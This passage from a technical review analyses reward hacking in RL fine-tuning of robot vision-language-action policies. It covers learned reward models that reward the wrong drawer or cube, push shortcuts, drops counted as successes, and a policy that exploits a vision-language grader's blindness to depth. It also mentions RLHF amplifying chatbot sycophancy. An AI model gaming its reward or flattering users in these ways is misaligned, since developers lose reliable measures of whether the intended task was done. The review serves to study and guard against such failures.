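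Both numbers come from the same scores. The 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, and Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of .914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850.$$

Five in six failures were easy ones, in which the robot had done little that could be mistaken for opening a drawer. These alone contribute 0.76 to the overall AUROC, so Robometer would have scored 0.76 even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success. If it had ranked every success above every wrong-object failure, its AUROC would have been only 0.93. The overall AUROC therefore mostly measures whether the model can recognise a robot that has achieved nothing.

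The masking was worse with the second starting policy. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 rollouts from that policy and the policies trained from it. Robometer's average score was .70 for wrong-object failures and .65 for successes, and in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts the policy opened the wrong drawer. The AUROC for successes against all failures was still .813.

### Which drawer the instruction names

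One explanation for these scores is that Robometer cannot identify which drawer "the middle drawer" refers to. Luo and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same videos with only the instruction changed. They used 3,584 rollouts from the starting policy and six trained policies. The table gives Robometer's mean estimated probability of success.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Videos where the middle drawer opened | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer opened) |
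|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | .68 | .62 |
| "open the top drawer" | .75 | .60 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | .76 | .64 |
| "pick up the cup" | .01 | .02 |

Robometer's scores collapse if the instruction names a different kind of task. But asking for the top drawer raises the scores of videos in which the middle drawer opened and barely changes the scores of videos in which the top drawer opened. RoboReward-8B has the same weakness. When the instruction named the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.91 out of 5 for rollouts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one.

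Robometer's training is a likely reason. Its mismatched pairs combine tasks from across the collection of recordings, so a pair might contrast opening a drawer with stirring a pot but will rarely contrast two drawers of one cabinet. The model can therefore get nearly all such pairs right without identifying which object the instruction names. Liang and colleagues' test of this ability has a similar gap. They scored successful videos against the instructions for several randomly chosen tasks and found that Robometer's scores favoured the matching pairs more strongly than those of the other reward models did. This is good evidence that Robometer can distinguish between tasks, but only weak evidence that it can distinguish between two drawers.

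Luo and colleagues connect the problem to documented weaknesses of vision-language models with spatial relations. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives some independent support. It uses Robometer as a reference standard for success and reports that Robometer was almost perfect on the simulated task group called Object, but noticeably worse on the groups called Spatial and Long. The paper suggests that similar data in Robometer's training may explain the good result, but gives no reason for the drop. Because Robometer also did worse on long tasks, spatial language can't be the only cause.

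These findings are compatible with the 85% success rate that Liang and colleagues reached with Robometer on a real arm. A reward model can distinguish two objects that look different but fail on two drawers that differ only in position. Because the outcome depends on which distractors are in the scene, testing a reward model in one scene gives little information about how it will perform in another.

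### Why success rises anyway

The second usual safeguard is to watch the success rate during training. Luo and colleagues explain why it also passes by applying the optimum under a KL penalty to whole classes of outcome. The share of an outcome class $c$ becomes

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]},$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its share under the starting policy and both averages are over that policy's rollouts. When optimisation is weak ($\beta$ is large), the share grows if the class's average reward is above the average over all rollouts, and shrinks if it is below. Wrong-object failures do not have to score higher than successes. They only have to score higher than the average rollout, and the average is low if most rollouts achieve nothing.

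For the policy trained on demonstrations, Robometer's mean reward was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 over all rollouts, which implies about .18 for other failures. A rough calculation treats every rollout in a class as if it earned that class's mean reward. With $1/\beta=2$, the weights are

- successes: $0.172\times e^{1.28}=0.619$
- wrong-object failures: $0.141\times e^{1.22}=0.478$
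- other failures: $0.687\times e^{0.36}=0.985$

Dividing by their sum, 2.081, gives about 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures. After the five Robometer runs, Luo and colleagues measured 27.4% successes and 25.0% wrong-object failures. The value $1/\beta=2$ was chosen here to bring success near its measured level, so the test of the formula is the wrong-object rate, which it predicts to within about two points.

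Luo and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, using the individual score of each of the 512 rollouts and choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward from training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured rises over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula correctly predicts that both rise but underestimates the increase in wrong-object failures, probably because fine-tuning a whole network also creates new behaviour.

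The formula predicted the size of changes less accurately for some of the control rewards. One came from a small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on simulator outcomes and that scored wrong-object failures below average. The formula predicted that training on this reward would raise success by 33 points, but the measured gain was 16. The formula correctly implied that wrong-object failures would not rise.

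*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models trained on human preferences. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, grows under weak optimisation if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. (The paper writes $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) The paper also gives an exact expression for the change in the share $p$ of an unwanted behaviour, and this change is proportional to $p(1-p)$. For example, if the drawer policy had opened the wrong drawer in 1% of rollouts before training instead of 14.1%, with other failures making up the difference and the scores and $\beta$ unchanged, the rough calculation would give about 2% after training.

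### When success collapses

Stronger optimisation can lead to two different results, depending on which outcome has the highest scores. The next table extends the rough calculation to both starting policies. For the second policy, Robometer's mean reward was .63 for successes, .70 for wrong-object failures and .34 overall. The table's figures are approximations for stronger optimisation than the PPO runs reached, since those runs changed the policies only a little.

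| $1/\beta$ | Demonstrations only: success | Demonstrations only: wrong drawer | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 45% | 46% |
| 9 | 59% | 37% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 96% |

For the policy trained on demonstrations, successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, so they eventually dominate. But wrong-object failures first climb to well over a third of all rollouts, and even at $1/\beta=50$ they are at least as common as at the start. For the second policy, wrong-object failures score higher, and success rises before falling almost to zero. The two cases look alike under weak optimisation, so a developer who stopped training at the first good success rate could not tell from that rate which case they had.

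Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a second set of experiments, which kept the second starting policy's movement network frozen. They trained only a selector that chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the network started from, a coarse version of DSRL. They used PPO in three runs and GRPO in two.

In total across the five Robometer runs on the drawer task, successes fell from 43 to 15 out of 224 rollouts, and wrong-object failures rose from 41 to 187. Robometer's mean score rose in every run, in one run from .30 to .79. Selectors trained on the ground-truth reward reached 173 successes and 10 wrong-object failures, so good noise sequences were available. On average, the Robometer selectors had moved 2.07 nats from a uniform choice, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three sequences instead of 24.

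Freezing a policy's weights keeps its action prior intact, but here the prior already contained the unwanted movement, and selection alone made that movement the robot's main behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* counts a run as reward hacking only if true reward falls, so these runs qualify but the main PPO runs do not.

Across all the experiments with frozen networks, 11 of 20 training runs made wrong-object failures more common. The pattern varied with the reward model and the distractor object. Luo and colleagues also tried LIV, an older model that scores how closely the final image matches the instruction. It never made the failure more common on the drawer task. On the stacking task, it did so in all four runs with a blue distractor cube and in none with a reddish one. Robometer did so in none of the runs with the blue cube and in two of five with the reddish one.

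In the 26 cases where Luo and colleagues could apply the formula, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. They set the optimisation strength in each case from the reward gain that training had reached, so these correlations test the explanation but not the formula's ability to forecast results before training.

### A prediction made before training

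Luo and colleagues applied the formula after training to the drawer runs that used Robometer's success probability, but on the stacking task they wrote down their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target and half the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position, regardless of colour.

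Because of that habit, if the policy comes to favour one position more strongly, stacks of the cube lying there replace stacks of the other cube. The effect of training then depends on whether Robometer scores a decoy stack higher than a target stack. With the reddish decoy, it gave higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions, whichever cube lay there, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would amplify wrong-object stacks only if the decoy occupied that position.

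| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reddish | .55 | .67 | Amplified | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Reddish | .73 | .52 | Not amplified | 18% → 0% |
| First | Reddish or blue | .67 | .67 reddish, .17 blue | Not amplified | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, with three Robometer runs per placement. Training on the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in every placement. In the two placements where Luo and colleagues predicted no amplification, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes was enough to make Robometer training teach the robot to stack the wrong cube instead of the intended one.

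The third placement was the most demanding test. With the blue decoy, Robometer's scores depended mainly on which cube the robot had stacked. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and the scores pooled over the two favoured the target's position. A calculation that treated each decoy separately predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall with the reddish decoy, but the share rose with both decoys, as the pooled calculation had predicted.

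This success also exposes a weakness of the method. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored .52 and the average rollout .34, so comparing the two, which worked for the drawer, would have wrongly predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks. Luo and colleagues got the right answer because they knew that the policy chose by position. Someone applying the formula to an unfamiliar policy would have to find out which behaviors trade off against each other, and a wrong guess can reverse the prediction.

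### How far the result carries to VLAs

Luo and colleagues studied two simulated tasks and tested only the drawer task on a real arm. The drawer scene also made wrong-object failures more likely to increase, because the upper drawer was partly open and a policy that succeeded 17% of the time had many poor rollouts that could turn into them. Such failures could increase less in a policy that already succeeds in 90% of its rollouts, since it has fewer failures and a higher average reward. The preprint is new, and no other group has reported replicating the experiment.

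The largest gap between this experiment and VLA fine-tuning is the policy. The diffusion policies had no language backbone and received no instruction, so information about which object to use, such as the middle drawer, could reach them only through the reward. A VLA receives the instruction at every step and might keep choosing the named object even if the reward doesn't distinguish between objects.

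However, existing VLAs do not reliably choose the named object. *InstructMove* (2026), a test of instruction-following among similar objects, examined cases in which π0.5 failed to reach the right one. In most of them, the robot lifted something else. In 15 of 18 such failures, the object it lifted shared a salient feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. For instance, when told to pick up a yellow lemon, the robot went for a yellow bottle of lotion. A reward model that overlooks the object's identity would reinforce rollouts like these.

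## Shortcuts that pass a correct success test

In the drawer experiment, the learned reward gave high scores to the wrong outcome. Computing success from the simulator's true state removes that error, but the test still checks only the conditions written into it. A policy can meet all of them in a way nobody anticipated, and whether that is a fault depends on what else the developers wanted.

### Pushing instead of grasping

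Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe such a shortcut in *SimpleVLA-RL*. They fine-tuned a variant of OpenVLA with GRPO in simulation, rewarding each rollout with 1 if the simulator registered success and 0 otherwise. On 12 two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, average success rose from 38.3% to 68.8%.

In one of these tasks the robot has to move a can to a pot. Every demonstration shows it grasping, carrying and putting down the can, but after reinforcement learning the policy pushed the can to the target position. It also learned to push in two tasks where the robot places object A to the left or right of object B. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", a push-driven shortcut. The table gives success rates on the three tasks for policies that started from 100 or 1,000 demonstrations.

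| Task | 100 demonstrations: before and after | 1,000 demonstrations: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Move can to pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place A left of B | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
| Place A right of B | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the successes were pushes, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from the shortcut. Tasks without a reported push also improved a lot. The success rate for picking up two bottles at once rose from 29.7% to 68.3% with 1,000 demonstrations.

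The demonstrations of the can task contained no pushes, so the pushing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the action prior blocks new behaviour. However, the training recipe deliberately weakened the prior. Li and colleagues sampled the policy's movement codes at a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1, which makes unlikely codes more common. For example, a code with a probability of 1% rises to about 5% if its only alternative has 99%. They also raised PPO's upper clip from 1.2 to 1.28 and removed the KL penalty, partly because the penalty might hold back new behaviour.

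On LIBERO's long tasks, training was equally stable with and without the penalty and reached similar success rates. The experiment did not compare how often the two policies took shortcuts, so the penalty might still have kept the robot grasping.

The first pushes plausibly come from failed grasps. A gripper that closes beside the can often knocks it along the table, and occasionally the can stops in the right place. GRPO reinforces these rare successes most strongly.

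### Whether a push is gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by whether a system achieves the intended outcome. If the developers wanted only to have the can next to the pot, the policy achieved that by a simpler route than the demonstrators took, so pushing the can was not specification gaming. Li and colleagues call pushing a more efficient solution and compare it with the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new reasoning habits under a similar outcome reward. They explain that pushing could emerge because it earns the same reward as grasping if the can ends up in the right place.

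Pushing the can instead of grasping it is a problem if the task was meant to represent others. Pushing may tip an open can of soup or bunch up a tablecloth, and it will also move a bowl that is in the way. If the team chose the task to train grasping for later use, the policy has learned to avoid grasping.

A specification could settle this by adding conditions on the route, such as requiring the can to leave the table, stay nearly upright and touch nothing on the way. The simulator has the positions needed to check all of these. Without such conditions, a push is a legitimate solution to the task as written, and any fault lies in the task definition. However, a rule that objects must leave the table would also forbid sliding a heavy pot that is safer to slide than to lift.

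Whether pushing an object counts as a shortcut also depends on the instruction. "Move the can to the pot" permits a push, but "pick up the can and put it by the pot" requires lifting. A test that checks only the can's final position rewards a push under both instructions.

### What the label leaves out

Some of the most detailed records of how robots succeed at tasks come from simulated robots that are not VLAs. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained a mobile robot from scratch to pick up, place, open and close things in furnished apartments. They logged events such as grasps, drops and collisions, and used the logs to sort successful rollouts by how the robot had succeeded. Their rewards included detailed partial credit, so the results don't isolate the effect of rewarding only success.

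Shukla and colleagues counted a rollout as a failure if the collision forces on the robot, added up over time, passed a limit. For opening and closing the fridge and a drawer, the limit was 10,000 newtons. An earlier version of the benchmark had no such limit for these tasks, so some of the rollouts that exceeded it would presumably have counted as successes. With the limit, the policies succeeded in 83% to 89% of rollouts in the training apartments, and the limit was the main reason they did no better. For picking and placing, a limit of 1,400 newtons, taken from industry safety standards, lowered success by 5% to 20% depending on the task.

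A search found no comparable figures for VLAs trained on success labels, and no documented case of a VLA learning to press harder because its reward ignored force. Wear is even harder to detect because it builds up over many rollouts that each look fine. Even *VLA-Stem* (2026), which adds a learned obstacle-avoidance mechanism to a frozen VLA, leaves contact and force to future work.

**Disturbing other objects.** One ManiSkill-HAB task requires the robot to take two items out of a fridge, one after the other. The completion rate dropped sharply at the second item, which Shukla and colleagues attribute to the first pick disturbing other things in the fridge. The success test for the first pick covered only the target item.

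There is also evidence of such shortcuts in VLAs. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated household robot in scenes with hazards such as fragile objects near the target or a knife balanced on an edge. They counted violations, including collisions and damage to nearby items, as a cumulative cost. In the hardest task, the robot had to find an object in another room and pick it up. Two policies trained by imitation succeeded in 14% of rollouts, with average costs of 14 and 32. A policy also trained with reinforcement learning for task performance succeeded in 60.5%, with an average cost of 43.

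A robot that gets further has more opportunities to hit things, which may explain part of the increase. But success did not require that much damage. A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with explicit limits on the cost succeeded in 63.7% of rollouts at a cost of 8.

A rollout can pass a success test even if its result doesn't last. Shukla and colleagues label a rollout a "dubious success" if the object reaches the goal and the robot returns to rest, but the object then rolls or falls away before time runs out. They use the same label when the robot opens a drawer and then accidentally closes it. Their headline measure counts both as successes because a rollout has to satisfy the test only once. Zang and colleagues' reward for their simulated VLA tasks also requires satisfying the test only once, but they don't report how often a lifted pot came down again.

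When placing groceries, the ManiSkill-HAB policies succeeded about equally often by releasing the object within 15 cm of the goal point and by letting go further away so that it dropped into the goal region. The simulator doesn't model breakage, so a dropped jar counted as a success just like one set down gently.

Shukla and colleagues then trained new policies by imitation on selected successes. A policy trained only on gentle placements still dropped the object about once for every three placements. A policy trained on equal numbers of placements and drops dropped the object 1.7 times as often as it placed it. The researchers suggest that dropping is easier to learn because it takes one gripper command, while placing requires coordinated movement of the whole arm.

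### Speed

A bare success label gives no credit for speed, except that the robot has to finish before the time limit. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, regard this as a defect, because once most rollouts succeed the label can't distinguish a direct attempt from a slow one. Their method, HABC, adds a cost for each step, as RECAP does, but keeps it separate from success. One network output predicts the probability $p$ that the rollout will succeed, and another predicts the number of steps left if it does. Each action from a successful autonomous rollout is then weighted in training by

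$$g = 1+\tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big).$$

Here $A_v$ is how much the action raised the predicted log-odds of success, and $A_e$ is how much it reduced the predicted number of remaining steps, minus the one step it took. A pause that changes neither prediction has $A_v=0$ and $A_e=-1$. Its weight is 0.80 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.26 when $p$ is 0.95. At $p=0.95$, an action that saves an extra step gets 1.74.

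The pressure to hurry is greatest when success is almost certain, which is often when a person would slow down to place an object gently.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC with π0.5 on three real two-armed tasks: zipping a pencil pouch, standing up a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and filling a snack bag and pulling its drawstring. Adding the speed term shortened successful rollouts by an average of 55, 162 and 32 frames, and also raised success rates. After further training, the best policies succeeded in 92%, 88% and 38% of trials, up from 36%, 44% and 12% with demonstrations alone. Much of the motion that the speed term removed was probably wasted, such as repeated grasps.

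But Fang and colleagues measured only success and episode length, so their results can't show whether the faster robot pulled harder on the zip. I found no documented case of a VLA damaging something because training rewarded speed.

### A gripper that only looks close

A reward model that sees only one image can judge that image correctly and still misjudge the scene. A student project tested this with a simulated arm that had to bring its gripper to a red target. The reward came from Gemma-3, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, which rated how well the arm was doing from camera images. The policy was not a VLA and had no demonstrations to start from.

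The weakness comes from how a camera forms an image. A point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ from a camera with focal length $f$ appears in the image at

$$\Big(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\Big).$$

A camera maps all points on a line through its lens to the same spot in the image. A gripper far in front of the target can therefore appear to touch it, and only the gripper's apparent size indicates otherwise.

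Before training, the students compared Gemma-3's ratings with the true distance between gripper and target. When the two were level with each other as seen from the camera, the correlation between rating and closeness was 0.6. When one was behind the other, it was −0.2, so the ratings contained almost no useful information about depth.

The policy then learned to exploit this gap during reinforcement learning. In trials with 100 random target positions, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The policy reached the target (a final distance below 0.05 units) in only 7% of trials. This is the same failure as the hovering hand from 2017, except that a vision-language model replaced the human raters.

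To fix this, the students scored half of the simulated environments from the side and half from the front, which they describe as randomising the camera. If the policy can't tell which camera is scoring it, it has to find a position that looks right from both, and only the target does. The corridor disappeared, and success rose to 41%, with 95% of rollouts ending within 0.12 units of the target.

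That is a clear improvement, but more than half of the rollouts still missed, and standard reinforcement learning with the simulator's own reward had already solved the task. The project covers one simple environment, and the students expect other exploits to remain after the fix. A VLA would start with real reaching movements, so it would probably be less likely to exploit the corridor. But stopping short of an object is a common error, and a reward that doesn't measure depth would reinforce it.

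### What simulators add

Ground-truth rewards don't depend on what a camera can see, but the simulator's physics is only approximate. ManiSkill-HAB updates its physics 100 times a second, so a gripper moving at one metre per second travels a centimetre between updates. The gripper can end up partly inside a thin object before the simulator registers the contact, and the simulator may then push the two apart with unrealistic force. A policy could in principle learn to use this force to open a drawer without holding the handle.

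A literature search found no documented case of a VLA exploiting such an error, but one would be easy to miss because a success rate doesn't record how the drawer opened.

Simulators also contain deliberate simplifications that can make a task easier than the real one. In the benchmark that ManiSkill-HAB rebuilt, the nearest object within 15 cm jumped into the robot's gripper, so the robot did not need to grasp anything. The handles on the fridge and kitchen drawers were visible but not solid. Shukla and colleagues added solid handles and required real grasps. Their policy for closing the fridge then succeeded in 86.8% of rollouts in the training apartments and in none in the validation apartments, where the open door stood against a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle. Earlier policies with the automatic grasp did not have this problem.

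Learned world models, such as the one in VLA-RFT, carry the same risk, and *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) argues that their prediction errors make VLAs more prone to reward hacking. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes to limit this by keeping imagined rollouts short and the policy close to its pretrained behaviour.

Moving a policy to a real robot should expose tricks that depend on faulty physics, since a drawer that popped open in simulation will stay shut. But poor transfer has many other causes. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the fine-tuned policy stacked bowls in 75.8% of simulated trials and 70% of real ones. For placing an empty cup, success fell from 94.2% in simulation to 10% on the real arms. (The paper's text names a different task, handing over a block, in place of the cup.)

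The model trained only on simulated demonstrations fell just as far on the cup, from 77.3% to 2%, so the drop is not evidence that reinforcement learning had found an exploit. *Ludi 0.1* (2026) describes a household robot system whose VLAs learned only from demonstrations, and it also reports that the best policy in simulation was not always the best on the real robot.

A shortcut that depends on a gap in the reward is more likely to carry over to a real robot, because it uses ordinary movements that work on real objects. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose on the real arm after training against Robometer in simulation. Pushing the can could well transfer too, if a real table has similar friction. Li and colleagues ran four tasks on real arms, but none was a task in which they had reported pushing.

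## Whether language understanding keeps the robot on the intended task

Unlike Luo and colleagues' diffusion policies, a VLA receives the instruction at every step, and its pretrained backbone already links the word "drawer" to pictures of drawers. The language prior, meaning what a policy or reward model inherits from this pretraining, might keep a robot on task for three reasons. First, the instruction might supply the goal even where the reward does not. Second, the backbone's knowledge might survive reinforcement learning. Third, in models that write out a sub-task before moving, the written sub-task might tie the movement to the plan. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

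### The instruction as a second source of the goal

The best case for the instruction follows from the formula for the KL penalty. The instruction $\ell$ enters through the reference policy:

$$\pi(x\mid o,\ell)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid o,\ell)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a VLA told to open the middle drawer does so in 30% of rollouts, opens the upper drawer in 3% and opens neither in the rest. If the reward is the same for either drawer, training keeps the ratio at ten to one. Even under very strong optimisation, the robot opens the middle drawer about 91% of the time and the upper drawer 9%. Luo and colleagues' policy, which started at 17.2% and 14.1%, would end near 55% and 45% under the same reward.

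This protection is only as strong as the preference the VLA starts with, and a reward that favours the wrong drawer can override it. With an extra 0.2 for the upper drawer and $\beta$ = 0.05, the robot in the example opens the upper drawer in about 85% of rollouts. The formula also describes an ideal update. In a real network, the preference could erode because a reward that is equal for both drawers does not reinforce using the instruction.

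Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more systematic studies of how reinforcement learning affects instruction-following in VLAs. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, they fine-tuned OpenVLA with PPO in simulation on a single kind of task, putting an object on a plate. The policy earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. For comparison, they trained OpenVLA by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, because adding more demonstrations beyond that number did not help.

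Training varied the object, the tabletop and the starting positions. The tests changed what the policy saw (vision), the task's objects, containers or wording (semantics), or the positions of the arm and objects (execution). The table shows selected results, averaged over three random seeds. A grasp counts if the robot picks up the correct object.

| Test | Grasp, imitation | Grasp, reinforcement learning | Success, imitation | Success, reinforcement learning |
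|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 92.2% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Vision: unseen table | 88.0% | 97.9% | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Semantics: new wording | 88.5% | 96.9% | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Semantics: unseen object | 81.8% | 87.5% | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Semantics: two familiar objects | 79.7% | 82.3% | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Semantics: two unseen objects | 65.6% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Execution: new starting pose of the arm | 64.6% | 91.7% | 33.9% | 79.7% |
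| Execution: object moved during the attempt | 57.3% | 89.1% | 28.6% | 74.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher success rate in every row. Liu and colleagues also compare how much of its original success each policy loses when conditions change, and find that reinforcement learning has a large advantage in execution, a moderate one in semantics and none in vision. With an unseen table, for example, the reinforcement-learning policy lost 10% of its success and the imitation policy lost 8%.

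However, some of the semantic tests are weak evidence of instruction-following. Each training scene contained one object and one yellow plate, so a policy could have earned the full reward while ignoring the instruction. A policy could also ignore the instruction and succeed in the tests with new wording and with a single unseen object. The instruction matters only when the table holds two objects or two containers.

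With two familiar objects in the scene, the policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning clearly uses the language instruction. It grasped the correct object 82.3% of the time, whereas choosing at random would give about 49%, half the rate in training conditions. Dividing each policy's grasp rate with two objects by its rate with one roughly estimates how often it chose correctly. For familiar objects, this gives 84% after reinforcement learning and 86% after imitation learning. For unseen objects, it gives 86% and 80%. The estimate is crude because a second object can also get in the way, but it suggests that reinforcement learning did little to improve the choice of object.

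Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came after the grasp. With two familiar objects, the reinforcement-learning policy finished the task in 91% of the trials in which it had grasped the correct object, compared with 77% for the imitation policy. This fits the individual rollouts, where Liu and colleagues saw the imitation policy sometimes keep trying to grasp an object it was already holding. A small test on a real arm, with 30 trials and six new objects, also favoured reinforcement learning, and the researchers again describe a difference in movement. The imitation policy tended to overshoot, while the reinforcement-learning policy jittered but corrected its position.

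The study is still somewhat reassuring, because training that never required the policy to read the instruction left it about as good at choosing between objects as imitation did. But Liu and colleagues report no comparable figures for the policy before reinforcement learning, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The simulator also checked which object the robot held, which made the reward sound, so the results don't show whether the instruction would keep a policy on the named object if the reward accepted any object.

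The main threat to this kind of protection is that a policy can learn to act on the scene alone if that scene always comes with the same instruction. π0.5 mixed up similar objects in *InstructMove*, which suggests that it had used only part of the instruction.

One way to break the habit is to keep the scene and change the instruction. *Mind to Hand* (2025) does this during reinforcement learning by randomly altering the target object or placement location in the instructions of recorded examples. No demonstration shows the correct movement for an altered instruction, so imitation learning could not train the model's movements on these examples. Training on them requires another way to check whether the output fits the new instruction. If that check is a learned reward that confuses neighbouring drawers, altered instructions will not teach the policy to tell the drawers apart.

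### Whether the backbone's knowledge survives

Training a VLA can damage its backbone even before any reward is involved. In a model like π0, ordinary training adjusts every weight that contributed to an error in the movement, including the backbone's. An action expert that starts from random weights makes large errors, and correcting them can overwrite what the backbone learned from language and images.

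Physical Intelligence's remedy is knowledge insulation, which puts a stop-gradient between the two networks. The activations pass forward to the action expert as usual, but its errors do not pass back. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_b) + L_{\text{flow}}\big(\theta_a,\ \text{sg}[h(o,\ell;\theta_b)]\big).$$

Here $\theta_b$ and $\theta_a$ are the weights of the backbone and the action expert, $h$ is the backbone's activations, and sg marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The flow-matching loss therefore changes only the action expert. The first term trains the backbone to predict text and a coarse, coded version of the movements. Amin and colleagues trained π\*0.6 this way.

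The stop-gradient blocks one way training can damage the backbone, but the backbone's weights still change because it is trained to predict the coded movements. In RECAP these movements come with the advantage tag, so an error in the reward can still reach the backbone. Insulation also does not force the action expert to use the backbone's knowledge. The expert could learn to rely on the activations that describe the scene and neglect those that encode the instruction, so the backbone's knowledge of language would remain intact but have no effect on the movement.

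**Little forgetting.** The strongest evidence that knowledge survives reinforcement learning comes from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained a VLA on a series of simulated tasks, one after another, with no access to earlier tasks. Such training usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The standard measure, negative backward transfer, compares the success rate $s_{k,k}$ on task $k$ just after the model learned it with the rate $s_{q,k}$ after it has gone on to learn task $q$. With $K$ tasks in all, the figure for task $k$ is

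$$\text{NBT}_k=\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{q=k+1}^{K}\big(s_{k,k}-s_{q,k}\big),$$

and the overall score is the average over tasks. A score of 10 means that success on an old task drops by an average of 10 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward from the simulator. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction $BA$, the product of two narrow matrices, to give new weights $W_0 + BA$. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 points, where a negative score means old tasks improved. Success on tasks the model had never practised rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points with other VLAs, simulators and task orders.

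They then removed one ingredient at a time, using the LIBERO tasks that test spatial arrangements.

| Training | Average success at the end | Forgetting (points) | Success on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| Small policy with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

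Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for each ingredient. Reinforcement learning samples actions from the policy, so it changes the policy's behavior gradually, while imitation raises the probability of recorded actions even when the policy was very unlikely to take them. A large network's weights can change in many directions without affecting old skills. The researchers measured how strongly updates for a new task interfered with the pretraining tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, interference was 0.02 for the large VLA and 0.16 for the small policy.

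LoRA's benefit seems to come from spreading changes evenly over the network. Even a much larger correction, with an effective size close to that of full training, produced only 0.6 points of forgetting. Under full training, the size of the change varied far more between layers, and the researchers suspect that a few heavily altered layers lost what they had stored.

In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than imitation. Forgetting with reinforcement learning was 1.5 to 3.7 points on three groups of LIBERO tasks and 12.8 points on the group of long tasks, compared with 6.8 to 25.2 points for imitation. On a real arm that learned four tasks in sequence, forgetting was 6.1 points with reinforcement learning and 18.3 with imitation.

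The two studies are hard to compare directly because their methods differ. The method in *Towards Long-Lived Robots* trains all of the model's weights, with a reward that measures how closely a chunk of actions matches a demonstration. To limit forgetting, it rehearses five demonstrations of each old task and adds a KL penalty. This full training lost far less than the 40.9 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so LoRA is not essential for keeping forgetting low. But rehearsal and the KL penalty did not prevent a clear loss on long tasks.

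Evidence from outside robotics also suggests that knowledge can survive RL fine-tuning. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) trained vision-language models with GRPO to act in four simple environments, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where success rose from 13.47% to 80.35%. The models also got better at answering questions about the images, and improved more than models trained by imitation. As the title indicates, they learned where to direct their attention, but their perception did not improve.

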